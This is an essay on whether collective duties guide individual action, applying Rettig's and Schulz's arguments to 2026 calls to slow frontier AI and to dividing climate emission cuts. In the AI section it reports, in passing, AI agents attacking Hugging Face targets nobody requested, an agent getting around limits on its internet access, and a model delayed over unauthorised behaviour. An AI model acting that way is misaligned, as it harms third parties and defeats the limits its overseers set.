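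A badly run charity raises a further difficulty. Rettig says that a group agent's duty passes the test if the group's procedure succeeds in distributing tasks. Suppose the managers of the charity that must deliver food quarrel and never tell anyone to buy the food or drive the lorry. The staff then don't know what to do, so the duty seems to fail. If that cancelled the duty, the managers could release the charity from its obligation to the village by quarrelling. More plausibly, the charity still has the duty and is failing to meet it.

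Unlike the charity, humanity has no managers who could have done better, so the example can't prove that humanity has a duty to end poverty. But it does show that a lack of clear tasks doesn't by itself cancel a duty. Anyone who denies that humanity has this duty needs a further argument, such as Collins's claim that only agents can have duties.

These objections do not refute Rettig's more modest conclusion that stating the end alone does not yet tell the members what to do. Schwenkenbecher defends collective obligations, but she accepts much the same point in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021). She writes that small cases allow clear-cut conclusions, while complex, large-scale problems do not.

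### Schulz's missing premise

Schulz also starts from the idea that moral duties must guide action, but he uses it to argue that collective duties must lead to conclusions about individuals:

1. Moral duties must guide action.
2. To do so, they must provide practical conclusions for those who have to act if the duty is to be fulfilled.
3. Fulfilling a collective duty depends on what individuals do.
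4. A collective duty must therefore provide practical conclusions for individuals.
5. An individual can act directly only on a conclusion about what she herself should do.
6. So fulfilling a collective duty requires such a conclusion for at least one member.

Step 3 is consistent with groups doing things that no member can. Two people can carry a sofa that neither could carry alone, but each still has to lift an end. Schulz defends step 5 with an imagined conversation. One person asks what she ought to do about climate change, and the other replies, "We ought to stop climate change," which may be true but doesn't answer her question.

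We can't work out what one person must do by putting that person in the group's place, as the example of the even numbers showed. Schulz makes the same point about the climate. Humanity may have a duty to limit global warming to 2°C, but it doesn't follow that any individual has that duty, which nobody could fulfil alone.

The inference lacks a distributive scheme, the moral premise that would connect humanity's duty to individual shares. Schulz compares the problem to dividing a birthday cake. Ten guests, including Fernando, together have a claim to the whole cake. It doesn't follow that Fernando should get a tenth unless we add the premise that the guests should divide the cake equally. Someone else might think that hungrier guests should get bigger slices, that everyone should get at least some, or that the guests should draw lots.

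People often overlook this premise because equal slices of cake seem obviously right at a birthday party. Schulz doubts that shares of collective duties are usually so obvious, since people constantly disagree about them. He also considers whether a collective duty already implies that each member should see to it that the group fulfils the duty. Perhaps it does, but to follow that instruction, a member must work out who should contribute what, which was her original question. Igneski's duty to help form an effective group leaves the new group with the same question.

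Schulz's standard of guidance is also more demanding than Rettig's in one respect. It requires that the group fulfil its duty if individuals successfully act on the conclusions drawn for them. Suppose the friends have a duty to provide a proper meal. An instruction to bring any dish would pass Rettig's test but not meet Schulz's standard, because they could all bring potato salad.

### Dividing a student protest

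The example of the Climate Society that must organise a protest shows how many ways one duty can be divided. Schulz assumes that the society has three student members and that the protest needs a permit, a publicity campaign and a banner. If each student does one job, there are six ways to assign the jobs. If a student may do several jobs, there are 27, including three in which one student does everything. Schulz adds that the students could split the jobs further, for example if one fell ill halfway through a job and another finished it.

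Schulz doesn't say how long the jobs take, but suppose the permit needs two hours, the publicity six and the banner four. Suppose also that Aisha knows the officials, Betty is good at publicity, and Carlos can paint but did nothing for the last protest. Each person's share then depends on the rule used to divide the work.

| Rule | Aisha | Betty | Carlos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does the job she or he is best at | Permit (2 hours) | Publicity (6 hours) | Banner (4 hours) |
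| The students draw lots, with this result | Banner (4 hours) | Permit (2 hours) | Publicity (6 hours) |
| Everyone works equally long | Permit and some publicity (4 hours) | The rest of the publicity (4 hours) | Banner (4 hours) |
| Whoever did nothing last time does the work | Nothing | Nothing | Everything (12 hours) |

If the students can do the jobs well enough, any row will result in a protest. Their duty to organise it gives them no reason to prefer one row to another, so they need a view on whether skill, luck, equal effort or past contributions should count.

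This doesn't mean a member may refuse a share whenever she thinks it unfair. Schwenkenbecher, whom Schulz quotes, observes that a person might cut her contribution to a colleague's farewell present if others aren't paying their fair share, but refusing an unfair share seems less acceptable when someone's life is at risk. For this reason, she treats questions about the division as secondary. Schulz agrees that the collective duty may still hold when the division is unfair, but he points out that members still need to know what they must do.

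### Where Rettig and Schulz part

Neither paper cites the other, but both hold that a statement of what a group should achieve does not by itself tell a member what to do. Both also connect duties with guidance, though they draw different conclusions from that connection. Rettig argues that if duties must guide action, and humanity's supposed duty to end poverty does not, then it is not a duty in the strict sense. Schulz assumes that some collective duties exist and argues that someone must therefore supply the premise that makes them guide individuals. He takes no position on which collective duties exist, so he could consistently agree with Rettig that humanity has no duty to end poverty, but he would not accept that it lacks one merely because nobody has yet divided the work.

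They also disagree about what is missing. Rettig thinks it is a procedure by which the group can assign tasks, while Schulz thinks it is a moral principle about who should do what. The difference shows up even in an organised group. If the Climate Society had a chairman who told Carlos to do all the work, each student would know what to do and the duty would pass Rettig's test. On Schulz's view, one could still ask whether this division was justified.

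In an unorganised group, a principle might sometimes be enough to divide the duty without a procedure. For example, a widely known rule might be that doctors should volunteer for two weeks a year and other affluent people should give two per cent of their income. A doctor and a shopkeeper could then each work out their own task, and the tasks would be of different types, without any organisation assigning them. Step 4 of Rettig's argument leaves out this possibility. He could answer that the rule merely creates individual duties, or repeat Meckled-Garcia's doubt that anyone could write a rule to cover every relevant circumstance. That doubt is as much a problem for Schulz, who argues that we need distributive schemes but doesn't propose one for poverty.

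Good principles won't help much if people follow different ones. Suppose Aisha and Carlos think that each student should do the job they are best at, while Betty goes by the lots. Aisha applies for the permit and Carlos paints the banner, but Betty applies for the permit too, and nobody does the publicity. Either rule would have produced a protest if all three had followed it. A meeting or a custom that all three knew about would have prevented the mistake, so Rettig is right that a procedure often matters even if it isn't the only solution.

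No rule for dividing the work of ending global poverty has enough support for Susan to assume that others are following it. She can still give food to someone in need, and she has good reason to. But she can't learn from the collective duty alone whether giving food is her share or whether she should be doing something else.

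## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI: a duty addressed to a whole industry

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the United States government to help make it possible to slow AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Both calls concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at the time. Nobody manages all the companies that build these models, so a company could agree that the industry should slow down and still not know what it should do itself.

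### What the employees and Amodei asked for

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It adds that people may need a way to gain time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support work with other countries on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

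Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People could therefore sign even if they disagreed about how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague".

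Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Companies had begun to use AI to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this would outrun efforts to keep the systems under control. The July attack on the AI company Hugging Face also alarmed him, because OpenAI's agents had gone after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

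1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

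Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators at once, without waiting for other companies.

### Which requests someone can act on

Admitting embedded evaluators passes Rettig's test, because a company can tell what type of action this requires. It can choose an evaluator, agree on terms, and give the evaluator's staff desks and access to internal systems without knowing what any other company is doing.

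The request to the US government is vaguer, since "support" could mean money, diplomacy or a new agency. But the government is a group agent, so it can assign the task to a department, whose officials can work out the details. Governments can also act on the call for global coordination, at least by opening talks.

A company can start on democratic coordination by inviting its rivals to a meeting. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei urging companies to set voluntary standards together while legislators work on laws. But a company can't tell in advance what limits they should agree on, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. For a company acting alone, this step therefore amounts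 to a duty to organise discussions with its rivals.

It is much less clear how to act on the sentence about slowing the pace. A company could start its next training run later, test a finished model for longer, keep the model from the public, or stop using it for research. Amodei says pacing means taking "adequate time" to make models safe, but that phrase is about as vague as "reasonable steps" in the debate about poverty.

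If companies made different choices about what to slow, each could slow something without slowing what worries Amodei. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that only withheld its new model from the public could still use it to build a more capable one.

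The clearest of these requests, for outside evaluators, also does the least to slow companies down, because evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast but can't make it stop. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, including an obligation to fix the faults evaluators find and a "clear allocation of responsibilities".

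In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, one of which specifies how to slow down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes it as a waiting period in which, for the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. An engineer who reads such a rule knows what she may not do with a new model and for how long. Someone still has to decide which models count as much more capable, but an agency could do that for every company at once.

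### What an employee might owe

The signatories of the July letter addressed their request to a government, so an engineer who signed it had no guidance on what to do herself. Schwenkenbecher's work on large, unorganised groups suggests what such an engineer might owe.

In *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations* (2020), Schwenkenbecher distinguishes two ways in which people without a common organisation can act together. In cooperative joint action, such as dancing a tango, each person's contribution depends closely on the others', so they need to know a good deal about one another's intentions. In distributive action, people contribute separately to a shared goal, as when neighbours take turns clearing rubbish from a beach. They need not talk to each other if a publicly known plan makes each person's part obvious and each has some reason to think others are following it.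 Schwenkenbecher's blog post gives the example of TikTok users who bought up tickets to a Trump rally in Tulsa, intending not to attend.

Large groups are much more likely to be capable of distributive action. Schwenkenbecher concludes that their members can share obligations to take part in such action, and she calls these massively shared obligations.

Signing an open letter is distributive action, since each person can sign independently and each signature adds to the letter's weight. Publishing the names also lets signatories see who else signed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Schwenkenbecher uses that term more strictly, to mean that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A list of names on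 a website gives people what she calls public knowledge, which means that most of them know something and most know that most do. She thinks this may be enough for many kinds of cooperation.

Slowing down a company's research from within is harder. An engineer who works at half her usual speed will probably delay very little, because a colleague can take over and there is no public plan for which tasks to leave undone. Twenty engineers who refused to start a particular training run might delay it, but that would be cooperative action, since each would want to know who else was refusing, and when, before risking her job.

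Employees can do some smaller things on their own. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's recruitment. But a candidate knows exactly what he is asking her to do, and it takes only one email.

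Schwenkenbecher regards massively shared obligations as collective only in a weak sense. Each person should contribute because of what they could all achieve together, but they don't have to answer for one another. When an obligation is strongly collective, members may also have to keep each other informed and do extra work if others drop out. Employees of the same company are closer to having a strongly collective obligation than scattered citizens are, because they can meet and notice who has stopped taking part.

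She also agrees with the political theorist Iris Marion Young that people's obligations depend partly on how much power they have to change a situation and how much they benefit from it. On that view, the chief executive, who can postpone a training run, and the new engineer, who can raise the matter with her manager, have different obligations even though they signed the same letter.

### What companies and governments did

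Some companies had stopped parts of their work before Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two measures the company took after the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks it paused the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in late September, after an agent had got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's unauthorised behaviour, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

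Each of these companies had found a fault in its own models or training and paused the affected work, so none needed an industry-wide plan to know what to stop.

Responses to the call for a general slowdown varied more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He apparently thinks each company can decide for itself when to wait. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

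By mid-October Anthropic had outside evaluators in place, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto their findings, but it could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public.

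OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and presented them as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that access chosen separately for each evaluation falls short of what Altman promised. The phrase "employee-like access" was clear enough for both companies to start work, but they did different things.

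At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large amount of data. According to Diario TI, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on future models, except for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites Reuters as noting that this period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

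Companies kept releasing frontier models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases gave little sign that the industry as a whole had slowed down, but they don't prove that the calls had no effect, because nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without them.

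### Pledges that depend on competitors

In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's first essay, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous, and earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the rewritten policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

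To apply the old pledge, Anthropic had to examine its own safeguards, but it now must also judge how far behind its competitors are, which they have good reason to hide. The new condition would also be a poor rule for a whole industry. If several companies were level and all followed it, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, however bad their safeguards were. Amodei has written that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this could easily happen.

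A company could instead promise to slow down if the others do. Suppose six companies make this promise, and each insists that all the others join. Suppose also that each is willing to join with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest. The slowdown happens only if all six are willing, so its chance is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53.

Each company is very likely to join, but the slowdown is only slightly more likely than not to happen. With twelve companies, the chance of a slowdown would fall to 0.28.

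The companies would do much better if they tolerated one refusal. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.531, and the chance that exactly one of the six refuses is 6 × 0.9^5 × 0.1, or about 0.354. The chance that at most one refuses is therefore about 0.89.

| Number of the six that must be willing | Chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.53 |
| At least five | 0.89 |
| At least four | 0.98 |

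However, the companies that slow down must accept that a rival may continue at full speed. If that rival could build a dangerous model by itself, the companies that slowed down may have given up a lot for little extra safety.

Real companies don't decide independently. A bad accident might persuade all of them at once, and one prominent refusal might discourage the rest. Some are also less willing than others. If five companies each have a 0.9 probability of joining and the sixth has only a 0.3 probability, the chance that all six join drops to 0.18. Zuckerberg's answer suggests that an agreement requiring Meta's participation would face this problem.

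Companies that are willing to slow down still need a way to tell whether the others have. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying commitments about pace. A company that lets them in therefore makes its own promises easier for competitors to trust, even before any agreement to slow down.

### Whether a company may wait for the rest

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. If the companies are in that position, each has a reason to break a conditional pledge once the others have kept theirs, so some form of enforcement is necessary.

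But some companies may prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race, perhaps because their managers fear what the race will produce. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Such a company will slow down if it is confident enough that the others will too, so evaluators might be enough, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would require penalties.

The main reason to let a company wait is that slowing down alone may achieve nothing. Its competitors would carry on, and it would lose money and influence that it could have used to make AI safer. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Aas required conditional readiness of the bystanders on the beach. The same requirement would let a company with reasonable doubts about the others wait, but only if it is really prepared to act. A company could show that it is prepared by publishing the conditions under which it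 would slow down and choosing in advance which training run it would postpone. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether it is ready to act or making an excuse.

One objection is that some ways of slowing down are useful whatever competitors do. Anthropic said it would use its delay to protect its next model from theft and to improve the model's alignment (getting it to behave as its developers intend), neither of which depends on another company's schedule. Anthropic chose to delay without a promise from anyone else, even though Amodei, according to Freedom Bunker, called the six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

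A more serious objection is that companies have a duty not to endanger other people, and such duties don't usually depend on what others do. A driver isn't allowed to speed past a school just because everyone else does. A developer with good reason to think its new model will break into a hospital's computers must hold it back, even if a competitor is about to release something similar.

Whether a company may wait for others to slow down therefore depends on where the danger comes from. If its next model would be reasonably safe by itself, and the danger is that the industry as a whole is moving too fast for anyone to keep up, then slowing down is a share of a collective duty and waiting may be permissible. If the model itself is dangerous, the company can't excuse itself by pointing to its competitors. Amodei seems to accept this in principle, since he writes that Anthropic would stop if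 it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would realise this and then stop.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules suited to companies with large legal teams let established companies write the rules and shut others out. Romero reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

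Anthropic sold its shares in November, and their price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to harm the company much. Their reaction is little evidence of why he ordered it, and a proposal can be right even if it benefits the person who makes it.

Amodei's proposed legislation would apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers Le Pogam, although a smaller company would face the rules as soon as it caught up. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow every safety rule. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for that.

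Who gains also depends on the distributive scheme, the principle that settles how much each company must slow down. If every company waited for the same six weeks, the leader would keep its lead. A waiting period before using new models for research would most slow the companies that rely most on AI in their own research. According to Diario TI, Amodei would let an agency block models above certain capability levels unless their safety had improved to match. The leading company would reach those levels first, so this rule might slow Anthropic more than its competitors. But a company with a large safety department would meet the conditions more easily, and Amodei proposes no specific levels from which to estimate how much the rule would slow each company.

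Someone has to set the figures in all these rules, and different figures would benefit different companies. Amodei agrees that the companies can't be left to regulate themselves, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants legislators to make compliance compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Trump opposed a slowdown in September, but the Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027.

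## Cutting emissions: one target and several rules for dividing it

Rules for slowing AI development would need figures that nobody has agreed on yet, whereas climate policy already has some. Governments have set a limit for global warming, scientists have estimated how fast greenhouse gas emissions must fall to stay within it, and some countries must by law cut their emissions by a stated percentage. Numbers suit this problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO₂) warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, so cuts in different countries add up.

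Dividing the cuts is harder than adding them up. Suppose three states, A, B and C, must together cut emissions by 100 tonnes. State A industrialised early and caused most of the past emissions, but is now the poorest of the three. State C became rich recently and has emitted little. The states could divide the cuts equally, in proportion to past emissions, or according to what each can afford.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
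|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Past emissions | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Ability to pay | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Each state picks the rule kindest to itself | 20 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

Any of the three rules would achieve the target if everyone followed it. But A would rather cut 20 tonnes because it is poor, and C would rather cut 10 because it has emitted little. B cuts 30, the smallest share any of the rules would give it. Together they fall 40 tonnes short of the target, although every state followed a defensible rule.

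The offers would fall short of 100 tonnes with other figures too, unless all the rules gave the same shares. The shares under any single rule add up to 100, and a state that picks the rule giving it the smallest share never offers more than it would under another rule. Raising the offers in proportion doesn't work either. Multiplying each by 100/60 gives 33.3, 50 and 16.7 tonnes, so B would have to cut 50 tonnes, though no rule requires more than 33.3 from it. The states need a common distributive scheme, or at least some limit on their freedom to choose one.

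### Pledges that states choose for themselves

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, states agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations (UN), described this temperature goal as addressed to "all parties as a whole", which makes it a collective duty. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that the opinion was unanimous but does not bind states.

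Each state also has its own duties to submit a pledge every five years stating how it will limit its emissions, and to take measures at home aimed at keeping that pledge. This passes Rettig's test, since a government knows how to write and submit a pledge. The agreement is much less clear about how large the promised cut should be. Each new pledge should go further than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", in light of its responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances.

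The Court rejected some states' argument that this left the content of their pledges up to them. It held that each state must do its utmost, and that the standard varies with factors such as the state's past emissions and level of development. This rules out a token pledge. But the Court did not say how much weight to give past emissions or ability to pay, which are the considerations that divided A from C.

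The Court also held that the pledges, taken together, must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. No state can ensure this alone, because the total depends on what the others promise. A government can check whether its own pledge is as ambitious as possible, but it can't tell from a collective shortfall how much is its own fault.

So far the pledges fall short. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) found that global emissions must fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to minimize the overshoot of 1.5°C. If countries fully kept their latest pledges, emissions would fall by only 11% to 15%, roughly a quarter to a third of the cut needed. Keeping those pledges and making similar efforts afterwards would limit warming to 2.6°C, compared with 2.8°C under current policies.

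Disagreement about fairness can't explain the whole gap. Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that Russia and Turkey submitted pledges that appeared less ambitious than their existing energy policies. A state could meet such a pledge without any new effort, which is hard to defend under any of the three rules. When states set their own shares, some may choose a rule that favors them, and others may not follow a rule at all.

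### A formula with a number for each country

The European Union (EU) has gone further because its institutions can pass laws that bind its members. Its Effort Sharing Regulation, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2023/857* (2023), gives every member state an emissions target for 2030. It covers buildings, agriculture, small industry, waste and domestic transport other than aviation. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2024) calculates that emissions from these sectors should fall to 40% below their 2005 level if all members meet their targets.

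The national targets range from a 10% cut for Bulgaria to a 50% cut for Germany, with Poland at 17.7%, Spain at 37.7% and the Netherlands at 48%. The formula starts from gross domestic product (GDP) per person, so richer countries must cut by more. In the original 2018 version, this gave targets between 0% and 40%. Legislators then adjusted the targets of countries richer than the EU average to reflect where cuts would cost least.

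The formula is mostly a version of ability to pay, but the choice of 2005 as the starting year also affects the result. Suppose two equally rich countries must each halve their 2005 emissions by 2030. If one emitted 20 tonnes per person in 2005 and the other emitted 10, the first may still emit 10 tonnes per person in 2030 and the second only 5. Someone who thinks everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere would reject this percentage cut because it lets the country that polluted more in the starting year continue to pollute more.

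National leaders had not settled on a single principle either. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, notes in its proposal for the amendment that they asked for the target to be met collectively and as cheaply as possible, while taking account of countries' different starting points, circumstances and potential for cuts. These aims can conflict, since the cheapest cuts may be in the poorest countries. In practice, a table of national targets settles the conflict, even if not everyone finds the result fair.

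The regulation also limits how much each country may emit each year in the sectors covered, which helps ministries plan for a distant target (European Commission, 2023). Countries can trade part of their allowances, according to the website Net Zero Compare. Suppose that cutting a tonne costs €100 in one country and €40 in another. If the first pays the second €60 a tonne to cut an extra 10 tonnes, the first saves €400, the second gains €200, and total emissions stay the same. Trade therefore lets countries decide who should pay for cuts separately from where to make them.

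The targets can still be too low in total, because a formula can divide any total, including an inadequate one. According to the European Parliament's *Binding annual greenhouse gas emission reductions by Member States (Effort Sharing Regulation)*, the Commission must report after each global review of progress under the Paris Agreement on whether the targets are suitable.

### A court that set a minimum

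Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the Netherlands to make it cut its emissions faster. In 2015 a district court ordered the state to bring emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, and the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order. The Supreme Court held that the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights require a state to take suitable measures against a real and immediate danger to its residents, and that climate change is such a danger.

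The figure came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In one of its scenarios, developed countries would cut their emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020 to give the world a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. The Dutch state objected that this target applied to developed countries as a group, not to each of them. The objection is logically fair, for the same reason that no single member of the Climate Society had a duty to organise the whole protest.

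The court accepted that the target was for the group but still applied it to the Netherlands. The climate treaties make each state individually responsible. They allow states to agree that one will do more and another less, but the Netherlands didn't claim such an agreement for this target. Dutch emissions per person were also very high, so it was not obvious why the country should do less than the group as a whole, and the state had given no reason.

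In effect, the court used an equal percentage as its default, and any state that wanted to do less had to explain why. If every member of a group cuts its emissions by 25%, the group's emissions fall by 25%. Many other divisions would give the same total, so the arithmetic doesn't show that equal percentages are fair, but they were a reasonable place to start.

The state also argued that an earlier EU agreement had fixed its share at a lower level. The court replied that this agreement did not replace the state's other duties, and that EU law allowed members to set stricter targets. A state can therefore meet its share under one division of the target and still owe more under another.

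The court held that dividing the cuts is in principle a matter for politics, and that judges should step in only when there is enough international agreement to identify a "minimum fair share". It chose the bottom of the range, without trying to work out exactly what the Netherlands owed, and left the government to decide how to make the cuts. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the order as implemented, but the pandemic also reduced traffic and industrial activity in 2020, so it is hard to tell how much the order achieved.

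Setting a minimum lets a court act before anyone has agreed on a full division, and it can stop a state from doing almost nothing. But the minimums may not add up to the target. In the example of the three states, the least that any rule requires of them is 20, 30 and 10 tonnes. Judges in each state could confidently order those cuts, and 40 tonnes would still be left to cut.

### Whether a tiny contribution can matter

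The Dutch court also rejected the excuse that the country's emissions are only a very small part of the world's, because any country could use the same excuse to avoid its share. It added that "no reduction is negligible", since the world can emit only a limited further amount before it exceeds a given temperature, and every cut leaves a little more of that amount.

Philosophers disagree about whether individuals have a duty to cut their emissions. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Sinnott-Armstrong argues that they don't, using the example of driving a car that uses a lot of petrol on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. The drive will not make future floods or heatwaves any worse. He considers a series of moral principles and finds none that convincingly explains why the drive would be wrong. He still thinks governments must act and citizens should press them to.

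The individual effects are small. The Mail & Guardian reports UNEP's estimate that 200 billion tonnes of CO₂ raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. At that rate, someone who causes 1,000 tonnes of emissions in a lifetime raises peak warming by half a billionth of a degree, and a country that cuts an extra 10 million tonnes lowers it by about five millionths of a degree.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) offers a way to count such small effects. Even if most acts change nothing, one of them may trigger a large harm, and we should take that chance into account. Suppose that 20 million people will lose their homes when emissions cross a threshold somewhere in the next 200 billion tonnes, and that any tonne is equally likely to be the one that crosses it. Each tonne then has a 1 in 200 billion chance of making 20 million people homeless, so the expected number of people made homeless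 is 0.0001 per tonne. For a lifetime's 1,000 tonnes, it is 0.1.

This reasoning depends on there being a threshold. *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2023) discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that may not have one. A thousand people each turn a dial that very slightly increases an electric current running through a victim. Together they cause severe pain, but the victim can't feel the difference any one dial makes. Kagan thinks some turn of a dial must make a difference, because the victim is comfortable at the start and in agony at the end. Julia Nefsky replies that the boundary between more and less pain may be vague, so there is no exact point at which the pain gets worse.

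In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky suggests that an act can help without making a difference by itself. She argues that a contribution is worthwhile if the good result may still fail to happen partly because too few people contribute. This explains why a contribution is pointless once success is certain or impossible. One could object that it is strange to say someone helped if everything would have turned out the same without her, though people often talk about voting this way.

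Kahn thinks that climate change has several thresholds whose positions nobody knows. If so, Kagan's method applies, but it may justify less than it first seems to. In the invented example, a drive that emits 10 kilograms of CO₂ would have an expected harm of one millionth of a home, which someone could weigh against an enjoyable afternoon. Kahn argues that an individual's main duty is to help create governments or other bodies that can prevent the harm fairly and reliably, and that people also have a duty of restraint when serious harm is close and such bodies would take too long to set up.

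Unlike the Sunday driver, a government sets policy that affects the emissions of millions of people, and it can change the law itself instead of pressing someone else to do so. This makes it easier to agree with the Dutch court about the Netherlands than to decide whether one person should stay at home.

### One state's responsibility among many

Countries also disagreed about whether one state could be held responsible for harm that nearly all of them helped to cause, and some told the International Court of Justice that this would be difficult or impossible. The Court replied that scientists can determine how much each state has contributed to current and past global emissions. An injured state may bring a claim against one wrongdoer without suing all the others.

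Such a claim rests on a state's breach of a duty, such as failing to regulate companies' emissions with proper care, rather than on the emissions themselves. The state can be responsible for the breach even if no one proves that the breach caused particular damage. But to obtain compensation, an injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" connection between the breach and its own loss.

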